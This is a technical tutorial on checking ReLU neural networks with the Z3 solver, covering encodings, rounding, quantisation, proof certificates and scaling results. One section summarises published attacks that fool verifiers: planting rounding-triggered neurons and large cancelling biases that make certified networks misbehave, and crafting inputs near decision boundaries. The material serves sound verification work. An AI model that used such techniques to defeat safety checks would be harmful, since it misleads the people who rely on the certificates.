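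Pivots also add non-zero entries to the tableau, because they substitute one row into the others. Z3 stores only the non-zero entries, which saves a lot of work when most entries are zero, but Bjørner and colleagues note that pivoting can make a sparse tableau dense. The rows of a fully connected network are dense from the start.

Long fractions also weaken bound propagation. Z3 doesn't derive new bounds from a row when doing so would require arithmetic on very large numbers, so bound propagation is likely to help less with a trained network than with the example network.

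Z3's developers built a version of the simplex solver that used floating-point numbers and a factorised form of the matrix. They found it impractical to make this version backtrack efficiently, so they kept the exact sparse tableau. Efficient backtracking matters because the search engine constantly adds and removes bounds.

Z3 developers Bjørner and Nachmanson describe exact arithmetic as a "show-stopper" for applications that consist mostly of linear programming, and give Marabou, a specialised verifier for neural networks, as one of two examples. They add that many such problems can be solved with fixed precision, or in floating point with guarantees about the result. Katz and colleagues likewise list floating-point arithmetic among the details crucial to Reluplex's speed.

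### The current arithmetic solver

Z3 has an old and a new general solver for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Solving in Z3* (2024) describes the new one as a full re-implementation of the original. According to Z3's *RELEASE NOTES*, the new solver became the default in version 4.8.9, with a warning that it was worse on several kinds of problem and that the developers might switch back. In version 4.12.3 it was the default for most uses, although it still trailed the old solver in some cases, and the notes up to version 5.0.0 list no later change to the default. They also list further work on its speed, including a more compact way to store long integers in version 4.15.6.

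The setting `smt.arith.solver` has the value 6 for the new solver and 2 for the old one, and Z3Py can print it:

```python
from z3 import get_param
print(get_param('smt.arith.solver'))     # 6
```

### What the engine leaves out

After Z3 translates the network into clauses and rows, nothing identifies them as a network. The atom p and the equalities h1 = x1 − x2 and h1 = 0 are separate items, linked only by the two clauses they appear in. Linear real arithmetic has no ReLU relation like the one Katz and colleagues added for Reluplex, so only the search engine can choose between a neuron's two linear pieces.

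Simplex gets no constraints from a ReLU until the search engine has picked one of its pieces. In the trace, h2 could therefore take any value after the guess that p was true. The arithmetic solver would have accepted h2 = 5, although the second neuron never outputs more than 1.

The big-M encoding behaves differently because its inequalities constrain h even when the 0-or-1 variable a has no value yet. Z3's arithmetic solver first tries an easier problem in which a can be a fraction, and with M = 1 that is enough to prove y ≤ 1 for the example network. If the easier problem has a solution, say with a = 1/2, Z3 creates the atom a ≤ 0, whose negation is a ≥ 1, and the search engine has to choose between them. The example is favourable because M has the smallest valid value and the network has only one hidden layer.

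The engine has no record of layers either. It can guess an atom from the fourth layer before any from the first, when the inputs to that fourth-layer neuron are still unbounded and the guess does little to constrain x. It chooses atoms mainly by activity, which is how often they have been involved in recent contradictions. There are no contradictions at the start of the search, so the engine treats a neuron that feeds the output through a weight of 5 as no more important than one that feeds it through a weight of 0.001 until contradictions begin to separate them.

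Mixed-integer solvers typically do much more analysis before each split and explore fewer branches. Z3 splits early and relies on learned clauses to narrow the search. That works well if the clauses are short, but dense networks tend to produce long ones. When a row proves a contradiction, every variable with a non-zero coefficient contributes a bound to the explanation. Bounds on the inputs drop out because they hold everywhere, but bounds on neurons stay because they depend on guesses. A row that involves 50 undecided neurons can therefore produce a clause with about 50 conditions, which rules out only one pattern in 2⁵⁰.

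Finally, the engine learns clauses only about atoms it already has. "The output is at most 1" would be a useful intermediate fact about the example network, but the formula contains no such atom unless the user adds it. Suppose we ask Z3 whether the outputs of ten copies of the network, each with its own inputs, can add up to more than 10. A person would prove that each output is at most 1 and then add the bounds. Z3 cannot reach a contradiction until it has fixed the pieces in every copy, because an undecided copy could add any amount to the total. Each copy has two main patterns, x1 > x2 and x1 < x2, which need different explanations, so the proof takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contradictions. For thirty copies, it takes more than a billion.

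Bjørner and colleagues give a similar example without a network. A chain of 100 steps runs from a₀ to a₁₀₀. Each step has two possible routes, through b or through c, and both imply that the next number is at least as large as the last. The claim a₀ > a₁₀₀ is therefore false, but this kind of search has no short proof of that unless the solver adds the intermediate comparisons, such as a₀ ≤ a₁, as new atoms. Z3 adds such clauses for equalities and bit-vectors. For arithmetic, Bjørner and colleagues mention them in their draft only as something that could work in theory.

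## Reading the answer: counterexample, proof or unknown

Z3's answers apply to the formula it received, which describes the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Z3 can therefore return `sat` with an input that the deployed network handles correctly, or `unsat` for a property that the deployed network violates.

### Running a counterexample on the real network

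Suppose again that the example network classifies its inputs as "different" when y > 0.5. Within 0.1 of the point (0.9, 0.2), only the input (0.8, 0.3) changes the class, because y is exactly 0.5 there. Z3 has to return that input:

```python
limits = [(Fraction(8, 10), Fraction(1)), (Fraction(1, 10), Fraction(3, 10))]
x = Reals('x1 x2')
s = Solver()
y = encode(layers, x, s)
region = [And(v >= RealVal(str(lo)), v <= RealVal(str(hi)))
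          for v, (lo, hi) in zip(x, limits)]
reply, found = find_violation(s, region, y[0] > Q(1, 2))
point = [found.eval(v, model_completion=True).as_fraction() for v in x]
print(point)                # [Fraction(4, 5), Fraction(3, 10)]
```

Neither 4/5 nor 3/10 is a 32-bit number. The nearest ones are about 0.800000012 and 0.300000012. The second is slightly above 0.3, so it lies outside the region, and a change of class there would not count against the property. The function below moves such a value to the nearest 32-bit number within its limits:

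```python
def to_float32(value, low, high):
    v = np.float32(float(value))
    while Fraction(float(v)) > high:
        v = np.nextafter(v, np.float32(-np.inf))
    while Fraction(float(v)) < low:
        v = np.nextafter(v, np.float32(np.inf))
    return v

p = [to_float32(v, lo, hi) for v, (lo, hi) in zip(point, limits)]
print(abs(p[0] - p[1]))     # 0.5
```

The inputs are now 0.800000012 and 0.299999982. Their exact difference is about 0.50000003, so in exact arithmetic the class stays "different" and there is no longer a violation. But this difference lies halfway between two neighbouring 32-bit floats, 0.5 and 0.50000006, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 0.5, so the running network does change the class.

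If running the network on the counterexample shows no violation, comparing its output with Z3's value, `found.eval(y[0])`, can help find the cause. As in the translation test, a large gap means that the formula describes a different network, so an `unsat` from that formula can't be trusted either. If the cause is rounding, the property still fails in exact arithmetic, so the run does not prove it. Running the network on a few thousand 32-bit inputs near the counterexample may find a violation that persists despite rounding.

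Some counterexamples in published benchmarks fail when the network runs as C code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translated networks from a verification competition into C and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had reported. They dropped 2 of the 208 properties listed as violated, because none of the eleven counterexamples reported for those two violated the property in C.

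### Asking for a clear violation

Counterexamples often sit on a boundary because simplex moves a variable only as far as it must to satisfy a bound. If the violation is y ≤ 0.5, Z3 may return an input with y = 0.5 even though the region contains inputs with y = 0.3. Adding a margin to the property forces a clearer violation:

```python
wide = [x[0] >= Q(7, 10), x[0] <= 1, x[1] >= 0, x[1] <= Q(4, 10)]
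print(find_violation(s, wide, y[0] > Q(49, 100))[0])      # sat
print(find_violation(s, region, y[0] > Q(49, 100))[0])    # unsat
```

The first query allows each input to change by up to 0.2, and Z3 finds a counterexample with an output of 0.49 or less. Rounding errors in this network are hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the 0.01 margin, so the counterexample will still hold when the network is run. The second query shows that the output never falls clearly below the threshold within 0.1 of the original point. Someone then has to decide whether an output equal to the threshold matters for the application.

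### What "unsat" proves

An `unsat` proves that the network in the formula, evaluated without rounding, has the property for every real-valued input in the region. (If the region is empty, the proof is vacuous.) The deployed network may still break the property, as this one-neuron network shows:

```python
v = Real('v')
t = Solver()
t.add(v >= 0, v <= 1, relu(v + 100000000) - 100000000 != v)
print(t.check())                                   # unsat

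big = np.float32(100000000)
print(max(np.float32(0.7) + big, 0) - big)         # 0.0
```

Over the reals, v + 100,000,000 is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and subtracting 100,000,000 gives back v. Z3 correctly proves that the output equals the input. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding any v between 0 and 1 rounds back to 100,000,000 and the network always returns 0.

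Using exact weights doesn't help, because a 32-bit float can represent 100,000,000 exactly and the error comes from the addition. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that exact verifiers in general check the theoretical network, which is a different function from the deployed one. One of its examples is 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

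### Attacks on verified networks

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are small, so to exploit them an attacker has to find an input close to a decision boundary or tamper with the weights.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did not alter the weights. They trained image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and checked their robustness with MIPVerify, a verifier built on a mixed-integer solver. They lowered the brightness of each test image until MIPVerify only just certified the network as robust on it. They then took the permitted change that brought the network closest to another class and added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels. They tested 32 images from each dataset on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, they found a misclassified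 image that MIPVerify had ruled out.

The success rate depended on the implementation. A fast convolution algorithm on a graphics card failed in 32 of 64 cases, and plain matrix multiplication on the same card failed in 8. MIPVerify also rounds its own calculations. Z3's exact arithmetic would avoid that rounding, but it would not change what the network computes.

Szász and colleagues tampered with a digit classifier by adding a few neurons. These neurons compute sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and switch the classifier to wrong answers when the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another got 0.11% right when PyTorch processed images one at a time on a graphics card, and 98.11% in batches of ten. They ran ten verifier set-ups on these networks, and none detected the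 precision trigger or the hardest of the order triggers.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that, like Z3, computes in exact fractions. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the gap between two class scores can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the gap at an input exceeds L times the permitted distance, no input within that distance can get a different class.

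L usually overestimates the change, and in three normally trained image classifiers this slack mostly absorbed rounding errors. Murray found false certificates only for specially constructed inputs at permitted distances below about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none for ordinary test images at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the one-neuron example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found a permitted image that the running network classified differently. Biases of 3,000,000 and 4,000,000 in the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

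Given these results, rounding is a modest concern for a network the user trained normally, except near a decision boundary. A proof over the reals offers little protection if the weights come from an untrusted source.

### A margin that covers the rounding error

Proving a slightly stronger property than necessary protects against rounding error only if the margin exceeds the largest possible error. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a network for input changes of up to 0.1 does not guarantee robustness to changes of up to 0.09999.

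The example network's weights are 1 and −1, so its multiplications are exact. Subtracting two 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1 introduces a rounding error of at most 2⁻²⁵, about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The final addition is exact because at least one of h1 and h2 is 0. A Z3 proof that y > 0.5000001 therefore guarantees that the running network's output exceeds 0.5, provided that the hardware rounds to the nearest number.

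A trained network needs a bound that accumulates the errors of every layer. Murray derives one and requires the score gap to exceed L times the distance *plus* the rounding bound. A second version tightens the bound with measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network. The table gives the percentage of test images certified:

| Network | Exact arithmetic only | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
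|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are very large compared with the permitted change. Another network with the same architecture but a different task lost only 1.16 percentage points. The method correctly certifies nothing at the standard distances on the networks with the added biases. In 16-bit arithmetic, it certifies nothing at all.

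### Floating-point formulas in Z3

Z3 also has a theory of floating-point numbers, in which every operation rounds as the hardware would. `RNE` stands for rounding to the nearest number, with ties going to the even one:

```python
from z3 import (FP, FPVal, Float32, RNE, fpAdd, fpSub,
                fpGEQ, fpIsZero, fpLEQ)
f = FP('f', Float32())
zero, one, big = [FPVal(c, Float32()) for c in (0.0, 1.0, 1e8)]
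z = fpAdd(RNE(), f, big)
h = If(fpGEQ(z, zero), z, zero)
t = Solver()
t.add(fpGEQ(f, zero), fpLEQ(f, one))
t.add(Not(fpIsZero(fpSub(RNE(), h, big))))
print(t.check())            # unsat: the output is always 0
```

This time Z3's proof applies to the running network, but the formula has to follow the deployed code's order of operations. Zucker's *Stupid is as Stupid Does* uses Z3Py to show that (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) holds for real numbers but not always for floating-point ones. Libraries can add the products in a 50-input neuron in an enormous number of orders, and the order they choose depends on the hardware and even the batch size.

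Floating-point formulas are also much larger. Z3 translates floating-point operations into operations on individual bits instead of using the simplex method, which handles a weighted sum as a single row. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers involves up to 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. About half of them drop out because the weight is known in advance, but a layer that connects 50 neurons to 50 others still produces around 700,000. Mixing floating-point and real arithmetic doesn't help, because converting a floating-point variable to a real one makes the formula nonlinear.

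Tools that verify C programs face the same difficulty. Manino and colleagues built a benchmark of 912 C programs, 450 known to be safe and 462 known to be unsafe, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier judged 11% of the programs correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. The verifiers averaged 42% correct on single layers but 3% on networks trained for control tasks.

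One of the programs tests SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases over the reals. In 32-bit arithmetic it does decrease, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

### Bit-vectors and quantised networks

A quantised network stores its weights and activations as small integers, often 8-bit, and calculates in integer arithmetic. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows, which removes most of the ambiguity of floating point.

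Z3's bit-vector theory models such integers exactly. For a version of the example network whose inputs run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the function `relu` works unchanged:

```python
from z3 import BitVec, ZeroExt
a, b = BitVec('a', 8), BitVec('b', 8)
a16, b16 = ZeroExt(8, a), ZeroExt(8, b)       # widen to 16 bits
out = relu(a16 - b16) + relu(b16 - a16)
q = Solver()
q.add(out > 255)
print(q.check())            # unsat
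```

Without the widening, the inputs 200 and 0 would give differences of 200 and −200, which a signed 8-bit integer stores as −56 and 56, so the output would be 56 instead of 200. If the deployed network does use 8 bits for these differences, the formula should too.

*Neural Model Checking* (2024) converts a trained network's weights and biases to integers by multiplying them by 2ᶠ and dropping the decimals, and it makes the bit-vectors wide enough to prevent overflow. With f = 4, a weight of 0.7 becomes 11, which stands for 11/16 = 0.6875. The multiplication 11·x can then be written as 8x + 2x + x, which needs only shifts and additions. Negative numbers slowed the solver Bitwuzla considerably, so the encoding keeps positive and negative weights in separate sums.

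The query has to describe the version of the network that will run, because a proof about the quantised network does not carry over to the original, or vice versa. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which the quantised network's results differed greatly from those for real and floating-point arithmetic.

Z3 handles bit-vectors by "bit-blasting", which turns each bit into a true/false variable and each addition into clauses about bits and carries. Bjørner and colleagues report that this works well for the 32-bit instructions of ordinary programs but poorly for 256-bit numbers, and that Z3 does little algebra on the bit-vectors themselves. Bounding each neuron's range reduces the work. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) first calculates these bounds, then deletes the branches of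 each activation function that no input can reach.

Quantisation does not make verification easier in theory. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that the problem is NP-complete for quantised networks of fixed precision, just as it is for networks with exact fractions. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one is believed to take exponential time in the worst case. According to Alsmann and colleagues, an earlier result made quantised networks seem harder to verify because it used a richer language for properties, which could refer to individual bits.

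Quantisation can also make an exact proof apply to a network that runs in floating point. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of one number and weights to multiples of another, so that every weighted sum is a multiple of the two numbers' product. If the rounding error is less than half that product, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value.

### When Z3 returns "unknown"

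For a ReLU network in linear real arithmetic, `unknown` almost always means that Z3 ran out of time or memory, or that the user interrupted it. With products of unknowns or exponentials, Z3 may also give up because its methods don't cover the formula. `reason_unknown` gives the cause in a short text, whose wording varies between versions:

```python
from z3 import unknown
s.set('timeout', 60000)               # milliseconds
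if s.check() == unknown:
    print(s.reason_unknown())         # for instance 'timeout' or 'canceled'
```

With a time limit, the same query can return `unsat` on a fast machine and `unknown` on a slow one. The `rlimit` setting limits the number of steps the solver takes instead, so it is a better choice for automated tests that should give the same result everywhere.

A dangerous mistake is to write `if reply == sat` followed by an `else` that reports the property as proved. The code then reports every timeout as a proof. It should test for `unsat` explicitly.

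A long search that finds no counterexample is not a reliable sign that none exists. In the main experiment by Manino and colleagues, ESBMC, a program verifier that relies on SMT solvers, gave no wrong verdicts but ran out of time or memory on 750 of the 912 programs. Of those 750, 374 were safe and 376 were not. Of the 162 it settled, 76 were safe and 86 were not, so a failure to finish did not indicate whether a program was safe.

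### Trusting the solver

You can check a `sat` answer without trusting Z3 by running the network on the counterexample. An `unsat` answer can't be checked this way, so a solver bug that produced one would go unnoticed. For about two years, for example, a faulty algorithm made the verifier ESBMC declare many unsafe programs safe, and its developers found the cause only after an early version of the benchmark appeared. Manino and colleagues count 295 wrong verdicts before the repair and none in the next version.

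Z3 has had bugs too, including the wrong maximum from its optimiser that its developers fixed in 2026. Its repository now includes the start of a formal check of its floating-point simplifications. The file `IEEE754.fst`, written in the proof language F*, assumes the rules of floating-point arithmetic as axioms and does not derive them from the numbers' bit-level representation.

The simplest protection is a second solver:

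```python
s.add(region + [Not(y[0] > Q(49, 100))])
with open('query.smt2', 'w') as file:
    file.write('(set-logic QF_LRA)\n' + s.to_smt2())
```

cvc5, Yices2 or OpenSMT can then read the file. Independent solvers are unlikely to share a bug, so two `unsat` answers are much stronger evidence than one. They don't protect against a mistake in the formula, because both solvers receive the same one.

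#### Certificates

A certificate is a piece of evidence that a short program can check without repeating the search. For a contradiction in linear arithmetic, the multipliers from Farkas' lemma are enough. Take the property y ≤ 1.1 for the example network, on the branch where the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. Four inequalities contradict each other there:

```
 x1               ≤  1
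      −x2         ≤  0
−x1 + x2  + y     ≤  0
            −y    ≤ −1.1
```

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.1, so the multipliers are 1, 1, 1 and 1. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes exporting such lists as exact fractions and checking them in three steps: no multiplier is negative, all the variables cancel, and the total on the right is below 0. In Python the checker is only a few lines long:

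```python
def check_farkas(A, b, m):
    return (all(k >= 0 for k in m)
            and all(sum(k * a for k, a in zip(m, col)) == 0
                    for col in zip(*A))
            and sum(k * c for k, c in zip(m, b)) < 0)

A = [(1, 0, 0), (0, -1, 0), (-1, 1, 1), (0, 0, -1)]
b = [1, 0, 0, Fraction(-11, 10)]
print(check_farkas(A, b, [1, 1, 1, 1]))       # True
```

The solver that finds the multipliers can use fast floating-point arithmetic and doesn't have to be trusted, because a wrong list fails the check. Gokavarapu also shows that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables can always be proved with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, which keeps each certificate small.

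A proof about a whole network needs a certificate for every branch of the search and a check that the branches cover all cases. The example network needs at most four certificates, one per activation pattern. Proofs get very long for larger networks, partly because verifiers also record every bound they deduce. For instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, and the proof must include evidence for that deduction.

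*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for shrinking these proofs. It starts from the contradiction at the end of each branch, identifies the recorded bounds that the contradiction depends on, then the bounds those depend on, and deletes the rest. On average, depending on the benchmark, the best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while verification took 7% to 20% longer.

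Z3 can also produce a proof if the program calls `set_param(proof=True)` before creating any formulas and `s.proof()` after an `unsat`. Recording the proof slows the search. Any certificate covers only the formula, so checking it won't catch errors in translating the network into the formula or rounding errors in the deployed network.

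## How large a network Z3 can handle

Z3 has no fixed size limit for ReLU networks. In published tests, it ran for an hour without an answer on a network with 16 ReLUs, but took only 24 minutes to prove that two identical networks with 4,000 ReLUs each always agree. Solving time depends on how many combinations of active and inactive neurons Z3 has to rule out, which depends on the query as much as on the network.

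### The 2017 test on aircraft networks

The best-known measurement comes from Katz and colleagues, who compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems. They arbitrarily picked two of the ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers, and wrote eight queries of the form "can this output reach the value c?". The answer to all eight is yes. Each solver had a time limit of four hours. The table shows how many queries each one solved in that time:

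| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes |
| Z3 | 0 | |
| CVC4 | 0 | |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and their lack of direct support for ReLUs, which were encoded as if-then-else terms. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast whenever it could avoid case splits and timed out whenever it could not. Its big-M encoding used a "very large" M, which loosens the linear relaxation that Gurobi solves first, so a tighter encoding might have done better.

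The test used a 2017 release of Z3, which had an older arithmetic solver than the current default. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with a current release, but it would probably give a similar result, since newer versions have failed on much smaller networks. Specialised verifiers have improved a great deal. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed them 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu properties.

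### Networks with 16 to 64 neurons

Before Reluplex, SMT-based verification handled only tiny networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 method, which approximated sigmoid neurons with linear pieces, handled networks with fewer than ten neurons. Their 2012 follow-up reached about 20.

Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested solvers from a decade later. They trained small ReLU networks with nine inputs and three outputs (two temperatures and the torque) on sensor recordings from an electric motor. They then checked whether every output moves by less than δ when every input moves by at most ε. They ran 30 queries, covering five architectures, three values of ε and two of δ, with a limit of one hour each.

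Z3 settled 26 of the 30. All 15 queries with δ = 0.1 were `sat`, and none took Z3 more than 0.2 seconds. They were `sat` even when the inputs could move by only 0.001, so violations probably lay right next to the starting point and needed little search. The queries with δ = 1 are a better test, because every answer to them was a proof. Z3's times were:

| Hidden neurons | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
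|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 s | 0.07 s | over 1 hour |
| 32 | 0.14 s | 0.18 s | over 1 hour |
| 16 + 8 | 0.16 s | 0.15 s | 1.1 s |
| 32 + 16 | 0.55 s | 1.5 s | over 1 hour |
| 64 | 0.38 s | 1.3 s | over 1 hour |

Z3's time for the 16-neuron network rose from less than a tenth of a second at ε = 0.01 to more than an hour at ε = 0.1. The other three solvers proved the property at ε = 0.1 in under eight seconds. MathSAT and cvc5 settled 29 queries each, and Yices2 settled 26. Z3 was much faster on some other queries. For example, one proof for the 32 + 16 network took Z3 0.5 seconds and Yices2 nine minutes.

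Z3 did far worse in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023). A control barrier function marks out a safe region for a moving system, and the proof must show that the system can always be kept inside it. Z3 finished one of 24 queries, taking 16 seconds on a network with two inputs and two layers of ten ReLUs. It exceeded the time limit of three or six hours on the rest, including a network with only eight ReLUs and eight inputs. These queries also describe how the system moves, which generally involves nonlinear arithmetic, so the ReLUs are only part of the reason for the timeouts.

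### Ten Fourier neural operators

A Fourier neural operator is a network that imitates a physical simulation. Given the value of a quantity, such as the concentration of a chemical, at each point of a grid, it predicts the values at a later time. In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) translated ten small Fourier neural operators exactly into Z3. The networks had 85 to 117 parameters and modelled a substance that drifts, spreads and decays.

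The unusual part, the spectral layer, breaks the grid values into waves of different frequencies, multiplies some of the waves by learned weights, discards the others and adds the results back together. Each step is linear, so on a fixed grid the layer is equivalent to multiplication by one matrix. Baheri and Laguna Peralta found each column of the matrix by feeding the layer an input that is 1 in the corresponding position and 0 elsewhere. The matrix agreed with the original code to within 10⁻¹⁵.

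Take a grid of four points and a layer that keeps only the lowest frequency, the average, and doubles it. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) has an average of 1/4, so the output is 1/2 at every point. The other three columns are the same:

```
1/2  1/2  1/2  1/2
1/2  1/2  1/2  1/2
1/2  1/2  1/2  1/2
1/2  1/2  1/2  1/2
```

One learned weight has become 16 non-zero entries. In general, a grid of N points with H hidden values per point gives a matrix with (NH)² entries. The largest grid in the main experiment, with N = 32 and H = 2, gives 4,096 entries. A production network with N = 128 and H = 32 would need about 17 million per layer, which Baheri and Laguna Peralta consider far more than Z3 can handle.

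Six of the networks had one layer and no ReLUs, and four had a second layer with ReLUs. Baheri and Laguna Peralta checked two properties over all sufficiently smooth inputs. Positivity means that the network never predicts a negative concentration, and the mass property means that the average concentration never rises by more than 0.05.

| Property | Six networks without ReLUs | Four networks with ReLUs |
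|---|---|---|
| Positivity | 2 proofs, 4 counterexamples | 1 counterexample, 3 timeouts |
| Mass | 6 counterexamples | 4 counterexamples |

The two proofs took 0.1 and 2.3 seconds, on grids of 8 and 16 points. Neither involved ReLUs, so Z3 had no activation patterns to search. The proofs show that Z3 can handle the dense matrices at this size, but not that it can handle ReLUs.

Baheri and Laguna Peralta also ran a gradient search, which starts from ten random inputs and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. It found negative outputs on all four networks with ReLUs, down to −0.577 on one of them. Positivity was therefore false in all three queries that timed out, and Z3 had failed to find counterexamples that a simple search found. On the mass property, Z3 found the worst violation for seven of the ten networks, though the gradient search was competitive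 on the ReLU networks. The search used rough numerical estimates of the gradients, and Baheri and Laguna Peralta expect a better implementation to be stronger.

They also tried a "frozen" encoding that takes less computation. It runs the spectral layer on one reference input and treats the result as a constant. In the four-point example, if the reference input has an average of 1, the frozen layer always returns 2, even for an input with an average of 3, where the real layer returns 6. With this encoding, Z3 proved positivity for eight networks with up to 3,249 parameters in at most 2.2 seconds each, but the proofs apply to the frozen networks, not the originals. It also found four mass violations, one of which did not reproduce on the original network.

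### Why the problem is hard

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete: violations are quick to check but probably slow to find in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued this by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses with three conditions each, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example like this one:

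```
(a or b or c)  and  (not a or b or not c)  and  (not b or c or d)
```

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network needs three kinds of component, known as gadgets:

```
negation       1 − a
clause         1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))
conjunction    the sum of all the clause outputs
```

The clause gadget outputs 0 if p, q and r are all 0, and 1 otherwise. The ReLU stops a sum of 2 or 3 from counting for more than 1. The conjunction gadget therefore counts the true clauses. For a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, d = 0, all three clauses are true and the output is 3. For a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0, the second clause is false and the output is 2. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the output can reach 3.

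This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts fractions. If all four inputs are 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and the output is 3 for any puzzle. Katz and colleagues tried to rule out fractions with another gadget, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), whose output had to lie between 0 and a small number ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that x = 0.5 gives 0, which is within the allowed range, so the gadget does not rule out fractions. They replace it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

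They also show that one hidden layer and one output are enough. The example then takes 11 ReLUs: two for each input, which together compute |x − ½|, and one for each clause. The output is the sum of the four distances minus the clause ReLUs. It can reach 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true:

```python
C = np.array([[-1, -1, -1, 0], [1, -1, 1, 0], [0, 1, -1, -1]])
I = np.eye(4)
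puzzle = [(np.vstack([I, -I, C]),
           np.array([-0.5] * 4 + [0.5] * 4 + [1, -1, 0])),
          (np.array([[1] * 8 + [-1] * 3]), np.array([0]))]
v = Reals('a b c d')
s = Solver()
y = encode(puzzle, v, s)
box = [And(k >= 0, k <= 1) for k in v]
print(find_violation(s, box, y[0] < 2))    # sat, for instance a=0, b=1, c=1, d=0
```

A counterexample to "y < 2" is a solution to the 3SAT puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, and no known method does that.

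The other half of the proof shows that a violation is quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the input and running the network on it, but they did not show that the input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which leaves a linear program. Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is capped. Without a cap, verification remains NP-complete even if the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

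### The worst case and what happens in practice

A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. To prove ACAS Xu property 3 on 42 such networks, Reluplex needed 52,080 case splits, an average of 1,240 per network. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds fixed all the others as active or inactive.

Most patterns contain no inputs, which explains part of the gap. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, so 1,024 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 524,801 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible patterns. Zhang and colleagues had to consider only the regions that touched the edge of the safe set, and there were 548 of these for a network of this size.

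Z3 does not always benefit from clause learning, which seems to have saved very little time on the 16-neuron motor network. That network has at most 65,536 activation patterns, so a program that tried them one by one could have spent 55 milliseconds on each within the hour that Z3 used up.

Networks built from logic puzzles are also hard to verify at small sizes. Manino and colleagues included 96 of them in their benchmark of C programs. The verifier ESBMC solved all those with five logical variables and four of those with eight, 16 in total. The programs use floating-point arithmetic, which adds to the difficulty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a similar benchmark, Sat Relu, on which several specialised verifiers answered most queries in under 20 seconds.

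### Random noise does not remove the difficulty

The networks in these proofs have neat weights, such as 1, −1 and ½, but Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the difficulty can remain when the weights have some randomness, as trained weights do.

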